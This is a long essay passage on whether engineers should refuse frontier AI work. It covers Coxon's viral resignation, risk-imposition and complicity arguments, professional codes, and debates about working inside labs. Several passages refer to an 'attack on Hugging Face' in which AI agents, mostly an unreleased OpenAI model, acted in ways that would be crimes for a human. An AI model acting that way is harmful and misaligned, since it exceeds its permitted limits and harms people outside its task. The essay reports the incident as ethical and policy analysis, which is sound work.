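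Researchers who leave AI companies reach audiences of very different sizes. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares posts on X by three of them. Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days, and Coxon's thread that September passed 100 million within days. One person can account for several views. These three are also among the best-known departures of recent years, and an unknown engineer who resigns should expect a far smaller audience.

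Coxon also had help from three safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him within hours, and Samuel Marks and Joe Benton backed his account. They confirmed that people at Anthropic are afraid, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because they work at the same company and have heard many of the same arguments.

Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) reports that his resignation set off a flood of messages inside Anthropic. Colleagues evidently noticed, but the messages don't show that anyone changed what they were working on.

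Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The reaction in Congress was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg.

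Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress. But the Republican leaders who controlled Congress showed little urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its speaker planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres.

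Coxon clearly got politicians to talk about AI, but there is much less evidence that he changed what they did. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his post with bringing Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar together on a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and block catastrophically dangerous models. But Thune had told Reuters in late July, more than a month before the resignation, that he had been working on the legislation for quite a while. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence later in September, and it has not become law.

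### Why Coxon's warning spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, ChatGPT was about five months old and there was no public backlash for his warning to add to. By September 2026 Americans had turned against data centres. In one poll, 64% of respondents disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. Attitudes to AI itself had worsened too. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a survey in which nearly four in ten US adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

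Forlini adds that the attack on Hugging Face had given people a concrete example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. This may explain the contrast with Sharma better than the shift in opinion on data centres does, because his letter appeared just as that shift was happening but months before the attack.

Many Americans already believed Coxon's claim but paid it little attention. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from about three months before the resignation. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, yet only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. In those circumstances, a warning can succeed just by making people treat something they already believe as urgent.

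The posts also differed in content, and Coxon's claim was much easier to repeat. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030, while Leike complained that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Lichtenberg nevertheless calls the two posts nearly identical. Sharma warned of a series of connected crises in a letter that Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called "painfully devoid of specifics".

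Luck probably played a part as well. The scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, and so repeat it to others. A chance event, such as an early share from a popular account, can start one. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon is more likely to be right than Hinton or Sharma. Three posts are far too few to separate the effects of luck, timing and content, and the next person who refuses can't count on luck, timing or content to draw the same attention.

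### No evidence and no plan?

Coxon's critics wanted details. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" instead of giving examples of negligence that someone could correct, and predicted that the resulting anxiety would produce terrible policy. Forlini similarly complained that when a friend who covers the arts asked her what to do about the coming AI apocalypse, she found no answer in Coxon's posts, which appealed mainly to other researchers.

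Coxon didn't need secret documents to support his case, because he was objecting to a race that the companies run openly. The complaint that he lacked a plan is stronger. When he raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, he didn't say who would enforce it, which models it would cover or what would end it. Politicians who wanted to respond had no specific proposal from him to support or reject. Several promoted their own ideas, including a kill switch, a committee and a special session, none of which is a ban on improving capabilities. A refuser who wanted to change the law would probably achieve more by publishing a specific proposal the day they resign.

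A detailed proposal would also have given opponents more to attack, and fewer people might have shared it. Forlini herself thinks the vagueness may have helped in one way, by letting other worried researchers speak up without feeling that they had to prove everything first.

Warnings can also damage credibility. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine themselves. Bostrom lists this among the dangers of calling for a pause, since people may be less receptive to later warnings if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows. Coxon wrote only that AI's builders think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and survival until 2030 would not disprove that. But many people will remember it as a prediction, and they may be harder to convince in 2031 if no catastrophe has happened.

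## Whether taking part is wrong even if refusing changes nothing

An engineer might be right to refuse to build advanced AI even if the company hires an equally good replacement the next morning, nobody hears about the resignation, and superintelligence arrives on the same day it would have anyway.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish version of a 1975 essay, considers a scientist who agrees to improve chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would do it otherwise. Glover points out that a contract killer could use the same excuse, since someone else will always take that job too. Hardly anyone would accept the excuse from the killer, but it is surprisingly hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts only by their results.

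Refusal is permitted if the engineer does nothing wrong by refusing. It is admirable if it reflects well on the engineer's character, and required if taking the job would be wrong. Even if engineers are permitted to refuse, their colleagues aren't necessarily wrong to stay.

### Exposing people to risk without their consent

One argument for refusing starts from a right not to be put in danger. Its first two premises come from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), though that paper is about technology in general.

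1. Everyone has a right not to have others expose them to a risk of harm, although other considerations can override it.
2. They override it only if the exposure belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.
3. Companies that build advanced AI expose everyone to a serious chance of death.
4. No fair system of that kind covers this risk yet.
5. So building advanced AI now wrongs the people it exposes.

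Hansson thinks that adding up risks and benefits isn't enough, because the total ignores who bears the risk. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman could fix it but would have a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten, yet Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because sending him would be unfair.

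The usual objection to a strict right against risk is that it would forbid nearly everything, since driving a car or heating a house with coal also exposes strangers to a risk of death. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two replies: setting a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights, and letting people impose risks if they compensate those they expose. The paper finds practical problems with both, and concludes that the objection seems to defeat such a right unless somebody can justify a threshold. Compensation for human extinction would be impossible because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

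Hansson's answer is reciprocity. Other people's driving endangers me, but I may drive too, and we all gain from the arrangement. The exchange can be indirect, as when I live beside a factory whose product only you use and you live beside one whose product only I use. He also requires the exchange to be fair, because otherwise a society could give all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) also tries to avoid paralysis, by considering the rights of the people who impose risks as well as those of the people exposed. An engineer's freedom to choose a career matters, but it is hard to see how it could outweigh a serious risk to everyone's life.

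A 1% risk of death from AI is about as large as the risk an American runs on the road over a lifetime, since traffic accidents cause a little over 1% of deaths in the United States. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a tolerable risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. A 1% risk is a hundred times higher than even 1 in 10,000. But the size of a risk matters less than whether the people exposed gain from it and whether they have accepted it.

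Hansson's rule requires a gain for each person. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, so at a probability p of extinction, that person loses 40p years in expectation. Only survivors receive the benefits, so to compensate for the risk, advanced AI would have to give each survivor 40p / (1 − p) extra years of life, or something equally valuable. At 1% this is about five months, which better medicine could plausibly provide. At 10% it is 4.4 years. The required gain also depends on age. At 1%, a child with 75 years left would need about nine months, while an 80-year-old with nine years left would need about one month and probably has more to gain from rapid medical progress.

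The arrangement also has to be fair. Shareholders in AI companies could become very rich, while a farmer in Malawi bears the same risk and has no claim on the proceeds. And if people could get most of the benefits more safely by waiting a few years, those benefits don't justify taking the risk now.

Hansson doesn't require everyone's actual consent, because each person could then veto everyone else's driving, creating what he calls "a society of stalemates". Asking what people would agree to in an ideal negotiation doesn't settle much, because different people follow different rules when they face risks. Laws and elections are a rough substitute for consent, but governments have not yet set a limit on the chance of extinction that AI companies may impose.

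Polls suggest that many people are uneasy about the risk, and they certainly don't show that people consent to it. In the poll of American voters from the summer of 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and an earlier poll found 64% opposed to superhuman AI until its developers had met a safety condition. Someone who is afraid of flying can take the train, but nobody can opt out of this risk. The design agency Big Medium cites a 2025 Gallup study in which 64% of Americans planned to resist using AI for as long as possible, but avoiding AI would not protect them if superintelligence killed everyone.

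The argument doesn't depend on the value of future generations. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) doubts that AI will cause extinction but observes that nearly everyone, including most people who would welcome the end of humanity, agrees that such an extinction would be bad, at least because of the suffering and early deaths.

So the case against the companies is strong, at least if the risk is 1% or more, but it is weaker against any one engineer. In the worked example of a lab with 2,000 researchers, a year's refusal lowered the chance of extinction by about one in a million, which is the stricter of Hansson's two common limits. If the engineer's replacement is just as good, the engineer adds nothing to anyone's risk. Blaming the engineer then requires a reason to hold a person responsible for what a company does.

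### Sharing responsibility for what a company does

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong mainly carried out by others. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* sets out the philosopher's best-known example, the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. A member of a bomber crew could truthfully say that he had no effect on the number of people killed, but there would be something morally wrong with him if he concluded that the deaths had nothing to do with him. Kutz holds that people who intentionally take part in a group's wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make". Applied to AI, the argument is this:

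1. Someone who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is accountable for it, whatever difference they make.
2. Frontier AI companies are committing a collective wrong by exposing everyone to a serious chance of death.
3. Engineers who do capabilities work at those companies intentionally take part.
4. So those engineers are accountable for the wrong, even if others would replace them.

The best objection is that the bomber crews meant to destroy a city, whereas AI engineers mean to build something useful and hope that nobody dies. But the wrong in the second premise is exposing people to risk, and an engineer who believes in the danger knows that the work does this. A drunk driver also does wrong without intending to hit anyone. Lawson (2013) extends Kutz's principle to cover such cases, arguing that people are to blame for collective harms in which they knowingly participate.

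This extension applies to many more people. A payroll clerk at Anthropic also knows what the company does and helps it function. If the argument implies that the clerk is as guilty as the person who trains the models, the argument is flawed.

The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a way to separate them by treating blame as a matter of degree, given by the formula R × B × C + R × S. R is the person's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and knew what they were contributing to. B is how bad the main wrong is. C is the size of the contribution, including how central it was and how close it was to the harm. S is how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Lepora and Goodin don't discuss AI companies, and the scores below are invented.

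| Factor | Model trainer | Payroll clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (R) | 0.9: well informed, has other job offers | 0.5: knows less, has fewer choices |
| Badness of the wrong (B) | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution (C) | 0.5: close to the harm, but replaceable | 0.02: remote from it |
| Shared purpose (S) | 0.5: wants more powerful models | 0.1: mostly wants a salary |
| Blame | 0.90 | 0.06 |

On these scores the trainer deserves fifteen times as much blame as the clerk. The exact ratio isn't reliable, but the trainer would still deserve more blame under most reasonable changes to the scores. The formula also has a flaw, because its second product doesn't include how bad the wrong is. That part would add as much blame for eagerly sharing the purpose of a trivial wrong as for eagerly sharing the purpose of a massacre.

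Under this formula, being replaceable reduces a trainer's blame because it makes the contribution less central, but some blame remains. Coercion can remove blame entirely. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but has an R of zero. Few AI researchers can claim similar coercion, though those whose right to stay in the country depends on their job have less freedom than most.

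*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* instead proposes testing whether a person's professional role depends on the principles of the organisation they work for. A model trainer's job exists because the company wants more powerful models, whereas the payroll clerk could do the same work for a bakery. This test gives the same ranking without scores.

However, the trainer is complicit only if the company's work is itself wrong. If the public had accepted the risk, or if the benefits to everyone justified it, the trainer would have no wrong to share in. Lepora and Goodin also accept that contributing to a wrong can be the lesser evil, which is roughly how many people inside AI companies see their own work.

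### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children. George can't find a job, so his wife has to work, and the strain is harming the children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival without his scruples, who would probably push the research harder.

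Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would tell George to take the job. His family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams objects that this leaves out the difference between what George does and what the rival does. His objection can protect an engineer who refuses AI work:

1. People are specially responsible for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do.
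2. If an engineer refuses and a keener rival builds the system, the building is the rival's doing.
3. So an engineer who thinks the work wrong needn't take it merely because the rival would do more harm.

Williams calls the opposing view negative responsibility. It holds that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. He tests it with Jim, a traveller who comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. In Williams and Smart's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Williams grants that the deaths would in a sense result from Jim's refusal. But Jim wouldn't have made Pedro shoot anyone, and the captain would be lying if he said Jim had left him no alternative.

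Nineteen lives are a lot to give up for that distinction, and Williams doesn't claim that Jim should refuse, only that the utilitarian answer isn't obvious. In the case of AI, special responsibility for one's own acts can justify refusing when the harm to others is small or uncertain, but probably not when it is enormous. An engineer who knew that staying would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point would give up 82 million expected lives by leaving, which is much more like Jim's position. An ordinary researcher whose replacement would be slightly more eager is closer to George.

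Such a researcher has less excuse than George for taking the job in one respect, because George's children suffer if he refuses, while someone who can train frontier models can usually find other well-paid work. But the laboratory in the story exists to study weapons, whereas AI companies mostly sell software that people want. An engineer's objection, unlike George's, therefore depends on how likely catastrophe is.

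### Keeping one's own hands clean

Critics sometimes accuse refusers of caring more about their own purity than about anyone's safety. An advice columnist in *The New York Times*, quoted by Big Medium, asked a reader who refused to use AI whether this would slow the technology "or just make you feel righteous", and recommended joining an organised campaign instead. That is sensible advice for the column's subject, which was whether to let a chatbot sort a spreadsheet. But the columnist also thought the stakes were fairly low, and an engineer who fears extinction would disagree.

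Williams considers the same accusation against Jim, which he calls "self-indulgent squeamishness", and replies that it begs the question. Jim's horror at shooting someone expresses his belief that it would be wrong, so it is more than an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's. Calling him squeamish doesn't show that the belief is mistaken.

Glover objects that some strong moral feelings are worth overruling. A lapsed churchgoer may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, and someone revolted by experiments on animals may change their mind after thinking about the medical benefits. Neither has lost their integrity. Glover also retells a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an angel tries to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold to escape with her, she kicks them away, shouting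 that it is her onion, and it breaks. Glover thinks someone who lets nineteen people die to protect their own integrity resembles the old woman.

It is fair to call refusal selfish if it makes other people worse off. But if the engineer's replacement is exactly as good, refusing leaves nobody else worse off. A critic who calls refusal selfish therefore has to show that the engineer would have done some good by staying, which means giving up the claim that the engineer is perfectly replaceable. Refusing can also be a sacrifice for the refuser, as it was for Jacob Coxon.

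Glover separates judging a person from judging an act. He discusses the Soviet dissident Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person should refuse to take part in lies even if lies go on to rule the world. We can admire the honesty and courage of people who live by that principle and still think it sometimes leads them to the wrong decision. In the same way, someone can admire Coxon and still think he should have stayed.

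### Harms that many people cause together

Another argument concerns acts that seem harmless one at a time. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts cause a noticeable harm, each of them causes a hundredth of it.

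Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes a point about small probabilities that also applies to an engineer whose effect is tiny but real. It may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer would be badly wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, particularly if the reactor had many parts, each with the same chance of failing on any given day.

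If the effect is exactly zero, there is no hundredth to assign. For this case Parfit has two people shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made any difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. His solution supplies the first premise of an argument against building AI:

1. An act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.
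2. AI engineers together expose everyone to a serious chance of death.
3. Each of them knows this, and knows that enough others will take part.
4. So each of them acts wrongly.

The same principle would also give AI engineers joint credit for any diseases their systems cure. The second premise therefore has to be about the balance of harm and benefit, and whether the people exposed have accepted that balance.

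The replacement engineer is a more serious problem for Parfit's principle. Both of Parfit's gunmen fire, but a replacement engineer only waits, like a second gunman who stands ready in case the first loses his nerve. It is unclear how the principle applies here, because the waiting gunman hasn't shot anybody and the first has, by Parfit's measure, made no difference. Nearly everyone would still call the first gunman a murderer, which I take as a sign that the principle is incomplete.

 
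The verdict on the gunman seems to rest on Williams's premise, that people answer for what they do themselves.

Asking "what if everyone did that?", as Andy Matuschak did, doesn't solve the problem either. Glover cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how one describes the act. The result might be terrible if every engineer took an AI job, but if they each did so when an equally good replacement would otherwise have taken it, the result would be the same as if they had all refused.

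Dividing the total harm by the number of people involved is also a mistake. If the expected deaths from a 1% risk are split among a lab's 2,000 researchers, each one's share is 41,000, but one refusal wouldn't save 41,000 lives. Parfit illustrates the error with a rescue. Four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone elsewhere. If each rescuer is credited with an equal share of the lives saved, the fifth saves 20 by joining and only ten by going elsewhere. But the four can save the miners without help, so joining them saves no one and leaves ten people to die who could have been saved.

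Glover himself relies more on side effects. A weapons scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, slightly lowers the prestige of weapons work among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of their life. But Glover admits that side effects can favour taking the job for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers, which is close to George's situation.

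### What professional codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people who work in computing, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, members must avoid harm and report signs of danger in a system, and they may have to blow the whistle if their managers do nothing. They should take extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess those risks frequently while people use it, or not deploy it.

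That last rule fits frontier AI well, but it covers only deployment. If deployment means release to customers, the rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from an unreleased model. The code also doesn't require anyone to resign over a danger. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States is stricter when an employer insists on plans that violate engineering standards. Its members must then notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. Frontier AI has no settled standards of that kind.

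Most AI engineers also don't need a licence, so the worst penalty they could face for ignoring the ACM's code is losing their membership. The codes require engineers to speak up about grave risks and give them good grounds for declining to help release a dangerous system, but don't require them to refuse AI development altogether.

### When refusal is permitted, admirable or required

Engineers are morally permitted to refuse this work at almost any probability of catastrophe. Nobody is obliged to work for an AI company, and for the reasons Williams gives, that remains true even if a more eager candidate would take the job. Someone who refuses over a risk they put at one in a billion may be making a mistake, but they wrong nobody. The main exceptions are people whose families depend on the salary, and the rare person whose departure would make a catastrophe much more likely.

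Whether a refusal is admirable depends on the engineer's reasons, how carefully the engineer thought them through, and what the engineer gives up. The danger also has to be realistic. Giving up a fortune over a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster would be sincere but show poor judgement. If the chance is 0.1% or higher, giving it up to avoid endangering strangers shows courage and concern for others, even if the engineer turns out to be wrong about AI.

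A duty to refuse requires much more. The risk must wrong the people exposed to it, as Hansson's rule implies it does when they neither gain enough nor have a fair say. The engineer must also share responsibility for that wrong, either by being complicit in it or by belonging to the group that causes it. The table applies these conditions to someone who trains frontier models. The middle column uses the formula for a person with 40 years left, and the answers in the last column are judgements.

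| Chance that AI kills everyone | Extra life each survivor would need | Must a model trainer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 years | Yes, unless the work itself makes catastrophe less likely |
| 1% | 5 months | Probably, while the public has no say in the risk |
| 0.1% | 15 days | Probably not, if most people would share the benefits |
| 1 in a million | 21 minutes | No |

The 1% case is the most open to dispute. AI could well give most people five extra months of life, so the answer depends on whether slower development would bring the same benefits at a lower risk, and on how much weight consent deserves. A payroll clerk at the same company would rarely have a duty to resign, even at 10%, because the clerk bears so little of the responsibility.

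Engineers have to use their own estimates of the probability of catastrophe, since there is no agreed figure. Someone who has studied the evidence and honestly arrives at 0.01% isn't acting wrongly by training models, even if the true figure is higher. Someone who has avoided the question has a much weaker defence, because people can be at fault for not knowing what they should have known. An engineer who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and does capabilities work anyway has the hardest position to defend, and needs a specific account of how the work makes catastrophe less likely.

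## The case for working inside AI companies, and the replies

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe work at frontier AI companies because they believe their work makes one less likely. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, four years after he broke the argument about power-seeking AI into six premises, and explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). By then he gave a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's entire future.

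### Carlsmith's decision

Anthropic hired Carlsmith to help write the specification for Claude, which sets out the character and behaviour the company wants the model to have. In his essay, he writes that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He knows of no adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and he thinks the best available one is to get lucky or have weaker AI systems solve the problem in time. He also denies that medical and economic benefits justify the present risk. The only justification he accepts for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it otherwise.

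Carlsmith joined Anthropic because a frontier company can do some useful things that outsiders can't, or can't do as well. It can study the strongest models before anyone else sees them, publish what it learns about aligning them, and show the public when a model does something frightening. When it supports regulation or a pause, politicians can't easily dismiss it as ignorant of the technology. At the right moment, it could devote much of its computing power to automated alignment research. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh its part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without Anthropic.

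Carlsmith points out that comparing the world with Anthropic to the world without it is difficult, because the comparison has to include what the company's staff would be doing instead. If most of them were at OpenAI, AI might have advanced almost as fast. If the safety researchers worked for governments and non-profits, the world without Anthropic might be better at restraining everybody. Carlsmith is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

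Carlsmith's decision doesn't depend on the answer, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation. In a footnote, he grants that an employee usually strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm. But a particular job can be an exception, as a safety inspector's might be at a badly run chemical plant. Even a job that does good on balance could be wrong to take, perhaps because it makes the person complicit. Under some decision theories, people should also count the choices of everyone who reasons as they do. Carlsmith settles neither matter and relies instead on a fairly strong intuition that people such as Evan Hubinger are right to do safety work at Anthropic. That intuition is weak evidence because it concerns people he knows and is about to work with, but the safety inspector example supports the same conclusion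 without it.

In another footnote, Carlsmith considers whether Anthropic should stop so that companies reasoning in the same way would stop too. He replies that some competitors seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice is little evidence of what they will do. He still thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race alone.

He also concedes that the better wording his job could produce may do little about the worst risk. A specification can easily forbid a model to take over the world, but building a model that obeys is hard. He took the job partly to learn how frontier companies work in practice, after years of writing about them from a distance, and said he would leave if he came to think it was a mistake.

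### A careful developer at the frontier

Dario Amodei's broader argument defends capabilities work as well as safety work. He thinks the danger depends heavily on how carefully people build AI, so a careful company at the frontier can reduce the risk from the whole industry. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they have to match its practices to compete for staff. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

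There is some evidence for the effect. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied more capable models to stricter safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024) says the policy seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. Such policies later served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A campaign group proposing the same rules couldn't have shown that a leading company was willing to adopt them.

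The argument has also given OpenAI another rival to stay ahead of in the race. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees.

One Anthropic employee who does capabilities work has written that this work reduces existential risk on balance, but that there is around a 25% chance it is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. The same person thinks capabilities work at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world. With a 75% chance of doing good and a 25% chance of doing harm, the work is worth doing only if the harm would be less than three times as large as the good. That condition is easily met if the two are about the same size, but not if the good is a modest improvement in the industry's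 habits and the harm is much less time to prepare for a superintelligence nobody can control.

### Rogero's answer to engineers

Joe Rogero works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to developing superintelligence. In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), he writes that several software engineers have asked him whether they should work at a frontier company, and that his answer is always "No". He thinks these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, that none is on track to make it safe, and that most of their safety work enables or excuses further scaling. He then goes through the arguments for joining one at a time.

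The first argument is that insiders can do better safety research because they have the strongest models, plenty of computing power and talented colleagues. Rogero credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark studies. But he says the companies put far more effort into making AI powerful, will use any safety finding that helps them do so, and may forbid researchers to take their findings elsewhere. A reader asked how a company could align its models without alignment researchers to apply the results. Rogero replied that capabilities staff could probably use a reliable manual if outsiders wrote one. The attack on Hugging Face counts against that reply, because OpenAI already had a suitable monitoring system but nobody there had applied it to the tests.

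Insiders can also raise the alarm. Rogero objects that companies will keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, and that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. The danger may also never become obvious to everyone, so someone waiting for conclusive evidence could wait too long. In a separate comment, however, Rogero accepted that a few competent, safety-conscious people should probably work at the major companies, if only so that others know what is happening as secrecy grows, but he doubted that this justified one more researcher joining Anthropic. Jacob Coxon's resignation shows that a warning can spread widely without secret evidence, though far fewer people would have listened if he had never worked there.

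Rogero is less sympathetic to the idea of steering a company from within. A new employee would have to gain influence without absorbing the company's outlook, then push against its financial interests and survive the backlash. He thinks safety-minded people at OpenAI tried this and lost. And because "the pace is set by the most reckless driver", even success at one company might achieve little.

Some people want to work at AI companies for the experience. Rogero answers that anyone a frontier company would hire for machine-learning research can probably do good research elsewhere already. That is convincing about technical skill, but less so about knowledge of how these companies make decisions, which Carlsmith hoped to gain and a future regulator would find useful.

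The last argument is "better me than the alternative", meaning that a less careful person might otherwise take the job. According to Rogero, this assumes that the newcomer won't be much better at building AI than the person they displace, that their work will improve safety, and that they could do nothing more useful outside. He considers the third assumption plainly wrong, because governments need technical help and the American public largely supports regulation. He also recommends independent research groups, including METR and Redwood Research. Researchers from both later investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI's offices, so people can sometimes get valuable access without joining a company, though these researchers needed OpenAI's permission.

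### Safety gains against speed-up

Readers of Rogero's essay tried to quantify the disagreement. One argued that if frontier companies have even a 20% chance of creating aligned superintelligence, a person who raises it to 20.01% has achieved something incredible. With 8.2 billion people alive, that increase would save 820,000 lives in expectation.

Another reader asked what harm might come with the increase. Suppose non-profit researchers would have an 80% chance of solving alignment if they had enough time. The person's work would then do net harm if it also sped up AI and lowered that chance by 0.0025 percentage points or more. This figure holds if the two groups' chances are independent and only one group needs to succeed. The company's extra 0.01 points matter only in the 20% of cases where the non-profits fail, so they add 0.002 points to the overall chance of success. The non-profits'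 loss of 0.0025 points matters in the 80% of cases where the company fails, so it takes away 0.002 points.

The 80% is generous, since a solution is useless if it arrives after someone has built a misaligned superintelligence. If the non-profits' chance were 20%, the insider could lower it by up to 0.01 points before doing net harm, four times as much. The first reader thought the whole debate depended on this and suggested that Rogero should argue that companies will fail at alignment while non-profits can succeed.

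If a year's delay cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, as in the worked example of a lab with 2,000 researchers, then a 0.01-point cut in risk offsets a speed-up of about 3.7 days. An ordinary researcher in that example changed the arrival date of superintelligence by only 50 minutes a year, so a safety researcher who cuts the risk by 0.01 points does far more good than harm, even if all their work also helps capabilities. But one invention that brings superintelligence forward by a month would do harm about eight times as large as that benefit.

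### How safety work makes AI more powerful

Safety research can make AI easier to sell. Few businesses would let an agent run their accounts if it sometimes deleted files or invented invoices. A researcher who fixes those faults makes the agent safer and more profitable, and the profits help pay for larger training runs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback did the same for chatbots.

Safety research can also improve the technology directly. Engineers can use a test for a dangerous ability to train models that score higher on it. Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a neural network, might reveal more efficient ways to build one. *A rocket interpretability analogy* argues that commercial incentives steer idealistic researchers towards this kind of work. It asks how keen they would be if they thought they were building tools for better products rather than saving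 the world.

Rogero supports many kinds of alignment research and expects many of them to advance capabilities very little. His main exception is automating AI research, which he thinks greatly speeds up AI development while doing little for alignment. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it accelerates AI. It adds that slowing down now could make later progress faster and more dangerous, because the supply of computing hardware would keep growing.

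A researcher can judge a project by asking whether the company would pay for it if nobody there feared extinction. Customers want agents that follow instructions, so companies will probably do that work anyway. Customers are much less likely to pay for research into whether a model is hiding its aims from its developers, so a worried researcher can add more there.

### The doomed climber

A stranger argument holds that safety work could make the eventual disaster worse even if it doesn't speed anything up. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has the same form:

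1. A serious AI failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people, will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.
5. So people shouldn't adopt safety measures for AI.

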